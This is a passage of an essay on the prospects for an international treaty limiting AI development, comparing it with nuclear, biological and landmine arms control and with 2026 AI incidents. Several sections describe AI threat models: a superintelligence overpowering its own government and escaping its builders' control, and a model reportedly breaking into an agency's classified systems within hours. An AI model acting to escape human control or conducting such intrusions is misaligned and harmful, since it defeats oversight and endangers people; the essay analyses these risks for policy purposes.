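The other candidate is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened the people who had to decide. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war, and nine months later their negotiators agreed on the ban. But other events make it less clear that the crisis led to the agreement. The United States and Britain had offered a ban on all but underground tests in August 1962, before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about a wider ban, but those talks had also stalled by the spring of 1963. Khrushchev accepted the narrower version in July, while the Soviet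 Union was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the ban.

A test ban would not have kept missiles out of Cuba, either. The remedy the crisis suggested was faster communication, since some of the messages that ended it had taken many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

Most likely, fallout created the public pressure and shaped the remedy, while the crisis made two leaders want an agreement with each other. The treaty reflects the concern about fallout, since its preamble mentions contamination of the environment and its ban exempts underground tests. One case can't prove this reading, and Kennedy had wanted a test ban before the crisis. But if it is right, no single AI accident needs to have all four properties, as long as several events together have them.

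### Candidate shocks in 2026

Four AI-related events of 2026 have attracted this kind of attention. Each of them lacks something.

| Event | Seen by the public | Traceable to AI | Frightening to leaders | Points to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school strike | Yes | Disputed | Little sign of it | Weakly |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Hardly | Yes | Yes, to one agency | A national one |
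| Surge in software flaws | By specialists | Yes | Not much so far | Patching |
| November outages | Yes | No | Possibly | No |

The worst of them took place in Iran. During the war that began on 28 February, Maven, a targeting system built by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision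 and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

Minab's main weakness as a visible shock is that it is hard to trace to AI. Old maps and tired officers have led to attacks on the wrong building in many wars without AI. The remedy is also less clear than it seems. The usual proposal is to require a human to decide on each attack, but if a human decided on this one, the rule was already being followed. It might be better to limit how many targets one officer can approve in an hour, but that is harder to put into a slogan or a treaty.

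The second event is nearly the reverse of the first. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

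In this case the link to AI is plain, and the findings evidently worried an intelligence agency. But the public cannot see them, and secrecy favors a national response over an international one. The agency reportedly wanted further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country. Her objection gives states a good reason to warn each other, but a government that learns how to break a code has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

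The surge in software flaws has a clear cause but few visible victims so far. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, a share that has hardly changed, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. But the natural response is to repair the software, which companies can do without a treaty and with help from AI.

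The outages of 11 to 17 November came closest to a public scare. They hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. The link to AI is too indirect to support a treaty. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can break things, which is the reason the director of national intelligence gave for the agency's outage.

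### Waiting for a risk awareness moment

Some people who want a limit on AI development accept that it is out of reach now and plan for what to do after a shock. In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI governance, developed this idea using the term "risk awareness moment", a point after which concern about extreme risks is so high that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". The cause could be a disaster, a persuasive paper or a slow accumulation of smaller worries. Guest thought that an agreement between the United States and China to regulate the training of AI systems would need such a moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries. He estimated that signing the agreement would take about four years from that moment, and put a 70% chance on it taking effect, formally or in practice, within six months of signature.

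The Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to work out whether that would be soon enough. It gave a 44% chance that American policymakers were already having such a moment in 2023, and slightly better than even odds that Chinese policymakers were. Failing that, it put the chance of one by 2026 at 60%. Overall, it estimated at least a 40% chance of concluding an agreement while one could still help.

Nobody can tell whether the forecast came true. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four days earlier President Trump had told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). If a moment is defined as whatever makes extreme measures possible,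 the only sure sign of one is that governments take such measures, and by then it is too late to use the concept for prediction.

Timing is a more serious problem. If the shock came today, Guest's estimate would put the signing at the end of 2030. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by that year. Others expect progress to take much longer, and the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But if Patel is right, the shock may come from a system too capable for a treaty to do much about.

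People may also blame the wrong thing. At the August 1986 meeting on Chernobyl, Soviet experts were frank about many defects but still tended to blame the operators rather than the system they worked in. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers had to revise their first report, after more information about the accident had come out. This did not harm the notification convention, since states can promise to report accidents without agreeing on what causes them. A limit on AI development depends more on that agreement. If investigators blame an AI disaster on a careless company or a missing safeguard, governments will regulate those things, perhaps rightly, and will not limit the size of systems.

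A shock could also speed up the race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. States took no longer than that to write and adopt the Chernobyl conventions. An unrelated shock can also end an agreement that was making progress. Bennett describes how the Carter administration pursued a ban on anti-satellite weapons with the Soviet Union, then dropped it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An AI-assisted attack that one power blamed on another would probably do the same to an agreement on AI.

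### A shock without a disaster

Defenders of the idea can answer some of this. Guest's four years is a best guess from a range of two to eight, and the Bristol centre first guessed one to two years, reasoning that frightened governments hurry. After Chernobyl, governments took five months, though the agreement was much easier to reach. Preparation also shortens the wait. The Chernobyl experts had the 1985 guidelines to work from, which helped them finish drafting in 26 days.

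Advances in AI may be startling enough to act as a shock without a disaster. The analyst djbinder, in the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. This was largely what changed the view of Patel, who earlier in the year had put superintelligence most of a decade away. Zaidi and Dafoe, in the AI Safety Fundamentals compilation, write that a spectacularly disruptive technology, like a sense of crisis, can widen the range of policies that governments will consider. They add that support for radical schemes can be "tenuous and fleeting", and that secrecy and security fears erode it.

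India's 1974 nuclear test is a better example of a harmless shock than the atomic bomb, which had destroyed two cities. Everyone knew what the test was, and it led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the group's members restricted what other countries could buy and gave up none of their own weapons. After a leap in AI, the leading states could well do the same, agreeing to keep the strongest systems from everyone else while continuing to build them.

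A leap would frighten leaders about their own programmes only if they saw a system do something its makers could not control, in a test that a rival's scientists could repeat. Governments could arrange such a test, and it would provide the traceability that Minab lacks without anyone dying. But a leader who fears that the rival will soon have the same system may respond to the test by ordering a bigger one.

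## The military value of what is banned

The third condition is that the banned thing has little military value. An AI treaty looks weakest on this condition, because armies already use AI and want more of it. A leader who sees a frightening AI system will also ask how useful it would be in a war.

Military value here means what a weapon adds to a state's power, given the other weapons it could use and how the enemy would respond. Poison gas can kill thousands of people, but an army with artillery gains little from it against soldiers with masks, and the gas contaminates ground the army may want to cross. More of a weapon also adds little when a state already has more than enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their tens of thousands of nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

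Bennett claims that successful treaties generally control things of limited use compared with the alternatives, and that no country has ever accepted, or ever would accept, a restriction that endangered its own security. A claim like this is easy to defend after the fact, because a state that signs has presumably decided it can live without the weapon, and one can always find some reason why its value was low. A fair test needs evidence from before the treaty about what the soldiers thought they were giving up.

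### Blinding lasers and germs

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese state company was advertising such a weapon at arms fairs, and the US Army had been developing one that fitted on a rifle. The protocol still allowed lasers that only dazzle, and it let armies keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, their main uses, even if these accidentally blinded someone. A soldier close enough to aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot instead, so the Pentagon gave up little when it cancelled the rifle laser that autumn.

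Biological weapons at first seem to have been just as easy to ban. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text of the Biological Weapons Convention that December, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

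The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and helped turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the truth until 1992. Bennett's database lists no confirmed breach of the convention. That may be right about the use of germs in war, but the convention also forbids making the weapons, which the Soviet Union did.

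American and Soviet planners valued biological weapons differently. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had really ended the American programme. If they had believed it, the weapons might have seemed even more valuable, since only the Soviet Union would have had them. The low value Americans placed on the weapons was enough to produce a treaty text quickly, but it did not make the Soviet Union comply.

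### The argument over landmines

Anti-personnel mines are a better test, because soldiers argued about their usefulness in public before the ban. In January 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together military experts from various countries, who agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. A month later the ICRC endorsed a total ban, and it then commissioned a study of what mines had achieved in war.

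The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) was written mainly by Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier who had advised the UN on clearing mines. Blagden looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. At best they had marginal tactical value in demanding conditions. An army that used them properly had to lay, mark, watch and maintain its minefields, which cost money, put its own soldiers at risk and made it harder for them to move. Fences, other obstacles and direct fire could do much of what mines did.

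The ICRC already had a position to defend, and Blagden had no access to classified material. But no army or military analyst seemed to have studied the question systematically before, even though defence ministries had been calling the mine essential.

American generals disagreed about whether they needed anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch quotes an April 1996 letter to President Clinton in which fifteen retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, called mines "not essential". *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that 24 retired four-star generals told Clinton in July 1997 that the responsible use of mines was "indispensable" to the safety of American troops. They cited studies suggesting that casualties might rise by as much as 35% without mines. The serving chiefs of staff also wanted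 to keep them.

The dispute was fairly narrow, because the Pentagon had already given up long-lasting mines everywhere except Korea. The 24 generals were defending mines that destroy themselves after a set time, or go dead within about 90 days when their batteries run out. The United States would not accept a ban on every type everywhere, and it stayed out of the treaty.

Rutherford wrote in 1999 that most states that sign such bans "give up nothing they need to defend themselves". Finland is an exception. It joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, although Finns overwhelmingly believed that their defence plans depended on mines and Russia had refused to join. BASIC, a nuclear disarmament think tank, attributed the decision to Finland's broad idea of security, in which a cohesive international community is also a vital interest. So a state may give up a weapon it values for reasons unrelated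 to the weapon.

### Mines become useful again

Finland changed its mind after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2025, the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty to give the four countries' forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed in April. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a charity that clears mines. Finland's took effect in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine cannot leave while it is at war, so it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, which the other parties say the text does not allow.

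Bennett had described this process in January 2025, two months before the ministers spoke. When a new situation makes a restricted weapon useful again, governments begin to see the ban as a weakness in their defences rather than a humanitarian gain. Bennett already saw signs of this shift in Ukraine, for cluster munitions as well as landmines.

Finland gave up mines and later took them back, though the mine itself had not changed much. Anna Savolainen examines both decisions in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From expendable to indispensable?", 2026), a study for Sweden's defence research agency, FOI. Savolainen lists politics in Washington and Helsinki, and Finland's population and economy, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage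 for the aggressor", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

Finland is moving to restart landmine production at home, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026). *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (The Moscow Times, 2026) puts the cost at about €100 million, or €100 a mine, which is cheap for a country with more than 1,300 kilometres of border with Russia.

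The mine ban has weakened but not collapsed. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members, including Norway, which also borders Russia. All five states that left border Russia, which uses mines and never joined the treaty. When they thought mines were nearly useless, Russia's absence mattered little to them. Once mines looked useful again, staying in the treaty meant giving up a weapon that Russia kept.

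### When both sides want the weapon

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were still militarily useful. The Soviet SS-20 was mobile and carried three warheads. The American Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about ten minutes, and NATO governments had deployed it despite huge protests. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

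Each government wanted to remove the other's missiles more than it wanted to keep its own. Gorbachev gave up weapons that could not reach the United States to remove weapons that could hit Soviet command posts with almost no warning. The treaty can still fit Bennett's rule if the missiles count as having low military value because both sides kept bombers, submarines and longer-range missiles that covered many of the same targets. But by that standard almost any weapon has low value to a superpower, so the rule excludes very little.

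The INF Treaty was not reached quickly. Talks began in 1981 and broke down for more than a year. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and complaining that China was free to build as many such missiles as it liked. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) treats the treaty's end as part of a wider dismantling of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

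Bennett's own findings are hard to reconcile with the low-value rule, the idea that states only give up weapons they don't want. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction have been the most successful group, although one would expect governments to be most reluctant to give up their most powerful weapons. Bennett suggests that states put more effort into these negotiations because the stakes are high, and that fewer states have to agree. The finding still counts against the rule, but it is not very strong, since Bennett chose the ten treaties in the sample for their success and about seven of them concern such weapons.

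### A better version of the condition

These cases suggest revising the condition to require that each party expect to be better off if all give up the weapon than if all are free to have it. The weapon can be very useful, as the Pershing II was, provided that the other side's use of it would do more harm than one's own use would do good.

This account makes two predictions, so it is more than the claim that states sign treaties they like. A state that is confident of winning an arms race will refuse a ban, because it does not expect its rivals to have the weapon for long. And a ban will weaken when an important state outside it takes up the weapon, as happened on Russia's borders.

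The revision also helps with a disagreement about uncertainty. Bennett finds that states are wary of treaties whose strategic effects are unclear, while Scharre thinks uncertainty can make a ban on a new weapon easier to accept. I think both can be right. A government that doesn't know who would win a race has a reason to call it off, but if it doesn't know what it would give up by signing a treaty, it has a reason to wait.

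Even when every party prefers mutual restraint, one might gain more by cheating. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because a hidden stock of missiles would have been valuable. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, probably because a hidden stock of them would be of little military use.

### What armies get from AI

The Maven targeting system mainly gave American forces speed in the war with Iran. Without such a system, analysts would have to sort through satellite images and intercepted messages by hand, and a moving target may be gone before they finish. The extra speed was probably a convenience against Iran, which could do little to stop American aircraft, but it could decide who fires first in a war with an enemy that has a similar system.

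The United States would have given up little in Iran by promising that a human would approve every attack, if humans were already doing so. It would give up more where people are too slow or out of contact, as when a ship has to shoot down a swarm of drones or an enemy has jammed a drone's radio link. States give up less by promising to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, since a state with missiles on submarines does not have to retaliate quickly. The military advantage lost by banning a use of AI therefore ranges from almost none to a great deal, and is growing where it is already large. Wan and colleagues urge governments to act before military plans depend so heavily on autonomous systems that no state can accept limits on them.

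AI is also becoming a weapon against computers. In April Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". After Anthropic publicly released a weaker version, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, which suggests it considers them valuable. Even a notice agreement could be difficult, since a state that warned its rivals about such a model would also reveal the model's capabilities.

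### Could a lead be decisive?

The argument for expecting much greater military value from future systems is that AI able to do the work of the best researchers would speed up AI research, so a country that is slightly ahead would pull further ahead. It would then design better weapons, break into its rivals' networks, and perhaps find their submarines and missile launchers. Its rivals could then no longer threaten to retaliate, and it could dictate terms.

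The political scientist James Fearon disputes the last part in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people.) He argues that AGI would not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or a perfect defence against them. The attacker would have to get a very complicated operation right the first time, without ever rehearsing it. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect them from networks or find other ways to deliver them. So even a country made far richer and stronger by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

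I find this convincing about invasion, but a lead would still be valuable. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a country that was decades ahead could do a lot to its rivals without invading them. Fearon's argument also makes a treaty easier only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, warns that a state may feel it has to attack first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces.

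Fear of a rival's weapon can also favour an agreement. The Soviet Union gave up the SS-20 because it feared what the Pershing II could do. A government that believes a rival's AI could disarm it likewise has a strong reason to want both sides to halt, unless it is sure it will build such AI first.

### The argument that superintelligence is worthless to its builder

People who want a ban on superintelligence often deny that there is a prize to race for. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that nuclear weapons are tools that people control, while a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in an online supplement to it, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* The argument has five steps:

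1. A superintelligence could overpower any government, including that of the country that built it.
2. Nobody knows how to make one do what its builder intends, or will know in time.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would probably kill everyone.
4. So a country that builds one ends up worse off than if nobody had.
5. Leaders who understand this will not build one, and will help to stop anyone who tries.

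People who expect a decisive lead already accept the first premise, or something close to it, since a system that can overpower every rival government could presumably overpower its own government too. They reject the second premise because they think the builder will stay in control. Miotti supports that premise with an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. People have controlled many things they didn't understand, including horses, so the estimate is weaker evidence than it seems. But it does mean that a builder who thinks a system is under control has few ways to check.

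The fourth step depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a government values a world without superintelligence at 0, controlling a superintelligence at +10, living under a rival's at −50, and everyone dying at −100. Suppose too that the first superintelligence built determines the outcome, and that in a race each side is equally likely to build it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the incentives change.

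| What happens | Value if the risk of catastrophe is 20% | Value if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| This state builds alone | −12 | +4.5 |
| Both sides race | −36 | −24 |
| The rival builds alone | −60 | −52.5 |

Both governments prefer a ban to a race at either level of risk, so the revised condition holds. At 20%, neither would even want to cheat. But if one government thinks the other will build anyway, it will race too, because −36 is better than −60. A ban could therefore be stable, but this doesn't mean the governments will reach one. At 5%, a government would gain by cheating, so a ban would need inspectors. With these numbers, the advantage of cheating disappears at a risk of about 9%. A government more than about 92% sure of winning would prefer the race to a ban at 5% risk.

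Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to gamble on a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But they think the odds are far worse, and that building a superintelligence would be suicide. If they are right, a state gains nothing by joining a race, and its only hope is to stop the others. They therefore want a ban backed by military force if necessary, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

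### Will leaders believe it?

The fifth step needs leaders to accept the first three, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is in question. Miotti reports that most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously. Some prominent people support restrictions, but few of them are in a position to sign a treaty. Supporters of the autumn 2025 call for a ban included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits.

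Believing in the danger may not be enough either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he also describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. These positions are consistent if he thinks that OpenAI can control the system or that someone else will build it anyway, and a president could reason the same way.

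History has more examples of states declining to use a terrible weapon than of states declining to make one. North Korea built nuclear weapons, but even it has never used them, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to its leaders knowing that nobody wins a nuclear war. This is good evidence that leaders avoid obvious suicide, but it doesn't show that they would decline to build superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue would kill people simply by being built.

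Each leader must also believe that the others think superintelligence is deadly. An American president who was certain that it was deadly, but thought China's leaders saw it as a prize, would be in the same position as the Biopreparat scientists who did not believe Nixon.

### Nobody knows where the line is

Even if every leader accepts that an uncontrollable system is worthless, they still have to know which systems are uncontrollable. Military value probably rises with capability until a system's makers lose control of it, and then collapses, so the most valuable system may be one just short of that point.

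A general deciding whether to approve the next AI model can judge only from previous ones, which were useful and mostly followed instructions. Each new model therefore seems to add a small risk for a real gain. But a government that accepts a 5% risk at each of ten steps accepts about a 40% risk overall, which it would probably have refused if asked to approve all ten at once. It also can't count on experts to tell it when to stop. The designers of the Bikini bomb understood its physics far better than anyone understands large AI models, and they still badly underestimated the explosion.

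States could set a limit on AI development well short of any plausible danger point. The limit would then forbid systems that their makers could have controlled and that armies would very much want. The claim that superintelligence is worthless does not apply to those systems. Giving them up would be more like giving up the Pershing II missile than giving up blinding lasers, and a state that did so would want good evidence that its rivals had done the same.

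## A narrow scope that can be checked

The fourth condition is a narrow rule that others can check, because how a government could get good evidence of its rivals' compliance depends on what the treaty forbids.

A rule is narrow when it forbids one specific, recognisable activity, such as exploding a nuclear device in the open air. "Do not develop dangerous weapons" is not narrow because it doesn't specify an activity. Narrow rules are easier to check because there are fewer things to look for, and because negotiators can choose to forbid the part of a problem that leaves traces detectable from far away. But everything outside the rule stays legal. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had both this advantage and this drawback.

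### Five years of argument about inspectors

A nuclear test in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test mainly produces a tremor, which can resemble an earthquake's. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on all tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that they concluded a network of 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The scientists left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide that a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors.

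Negotiations began that autumn and soon stuck on those two points. The Soviet government wanted to staff the posts on its territory mostly with its own people and to have a veto over inspections. American officials thought that seismic signals alone could not identify many underground events, according to the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a formerly secret account of the talks. They wanted a limited number of inspections each year to deter cheating, but Soviet officials held that each country's own instruments were enough. New American data then suggested that tests and earthquakes were harder to tell apart than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were wrong, but conservative senators were already demanding a system without gaps.

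The two sides came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. They agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, and to suspend those for a time. Their leaders only had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of a deal.

After that, the two sides argued about the number of inspections. The Americans asked for 20 a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have accepted six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He maintained that more than three would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

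The number of inspections mattered because it changed the odds of catching a secret test. If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the tremors, there were about 100 tremors a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty inspections would find at least one secret test about 90% of the time, five would find one about 42% of the time, and three about 27%. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Even a 27% chance of exposure each year becomes more than 60% over three years. Some American officials were willing to accept an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating.

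Khrushchev objected to inspections more because of what else the inspectors would see than because they might catch a violation. He wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let them in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

### Ten days in July

In 1959 the United States first suggested leaving underground tests out of a ban, and it did so again in 1961 and 1962. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the 1961 offer from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, which covered only tests in the atmosphere and needed no inspections. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing and replied that it would accept only a complete ban. On 2 July 1963, nine months after the missile crisis, Khrushchev reversed himself and said a partial ban was feasible because it avoided the question of inspections.

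Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, still had instructions to seek the widest test ban he could get. At their first meeting in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev refused even one inspection. He compared the American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Harriman's team telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were the experts on underground tests, but none of them answered. The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and had a text in ten days. Each side would monitor the atmosphere, the oceans and space with its own instruments, so neither would have to admit inspectors.

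The narrow scope made this treaty possible but does not explain its timing. Nearly the same offer had failed three times in four years. By 1963 the leaders' goals had changed, and the narrow text let them act on the new ones quickly.

The drawback was that testing moved underground, where it continued for three more decades. Testing even increased, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy had won the support of the American military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it ended the part of the arms race that people could see.

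The public still gained a great deal from the partial treaty. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. Five years of talks about a complete ban had produced no agreement, so without the partial treaty there would probably have been more fallout.

### Why inspectors are hard to accept

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors illustrates what Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), consider the main obstacle to arms control. They begin by asking why rivals don't agree to stop arming, since weapons are expensive and two rivals who both arm often end up in much the same position as if neither had. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side look wherever it likes.

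Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The first state will keep a deal only if cheating would cost it more, on average, than it would gain.
2. This sets a minimum chance of detection, which the authors call the transparency requirement.
3. If the watching state can reach the minimum with its own spies and satellites, the two can agree without inspectors.
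4. If it can't, the first state has to open itself to inspection.
5. Inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and using what it knows. This sets a maximum level of openness, the security requirement.
6. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The first two steps have a simple form if one ignores the discount that states apply to future benefits. A state will not cheat if

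(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − c

p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects it before it has succeeded. S is what the cheating state would lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from the weapon, and c is the cost of the programme. Suppose p is 10%, S is 10 and c is 1. If the weapon is worth 50, the watching state must detect a third of secret programmes in each period. If it is worth 100, the figure rises to 89%. The more useful a weapon is, the better the checking has to be, which is one reason military value and verification are hard to treat as separate conditions.

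In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. Perfect monitoring would leave each side no worse off than an arms race would, and both would save the cost of arming. A deal can become impossible because inspectors also learn other things about a state that is obeying the rules.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three different settings. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies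 could watch. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few weapons it had.

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging case. The Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not tolerate Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled on access to a single missile factory. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

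The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem with inspections did not cause all of that spending, since Hitler would have kept arming even if inspections had been less intrusive. Vaynman has since given politics more weight. Her book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

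### Technologies that are everywhere

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two properties. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely they have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might pick up. The paper classifies 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, for a total of 29 cases.

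| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements in both | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements in many, with restricted inspections or none |
| They look alike | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in three | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. One agreement |

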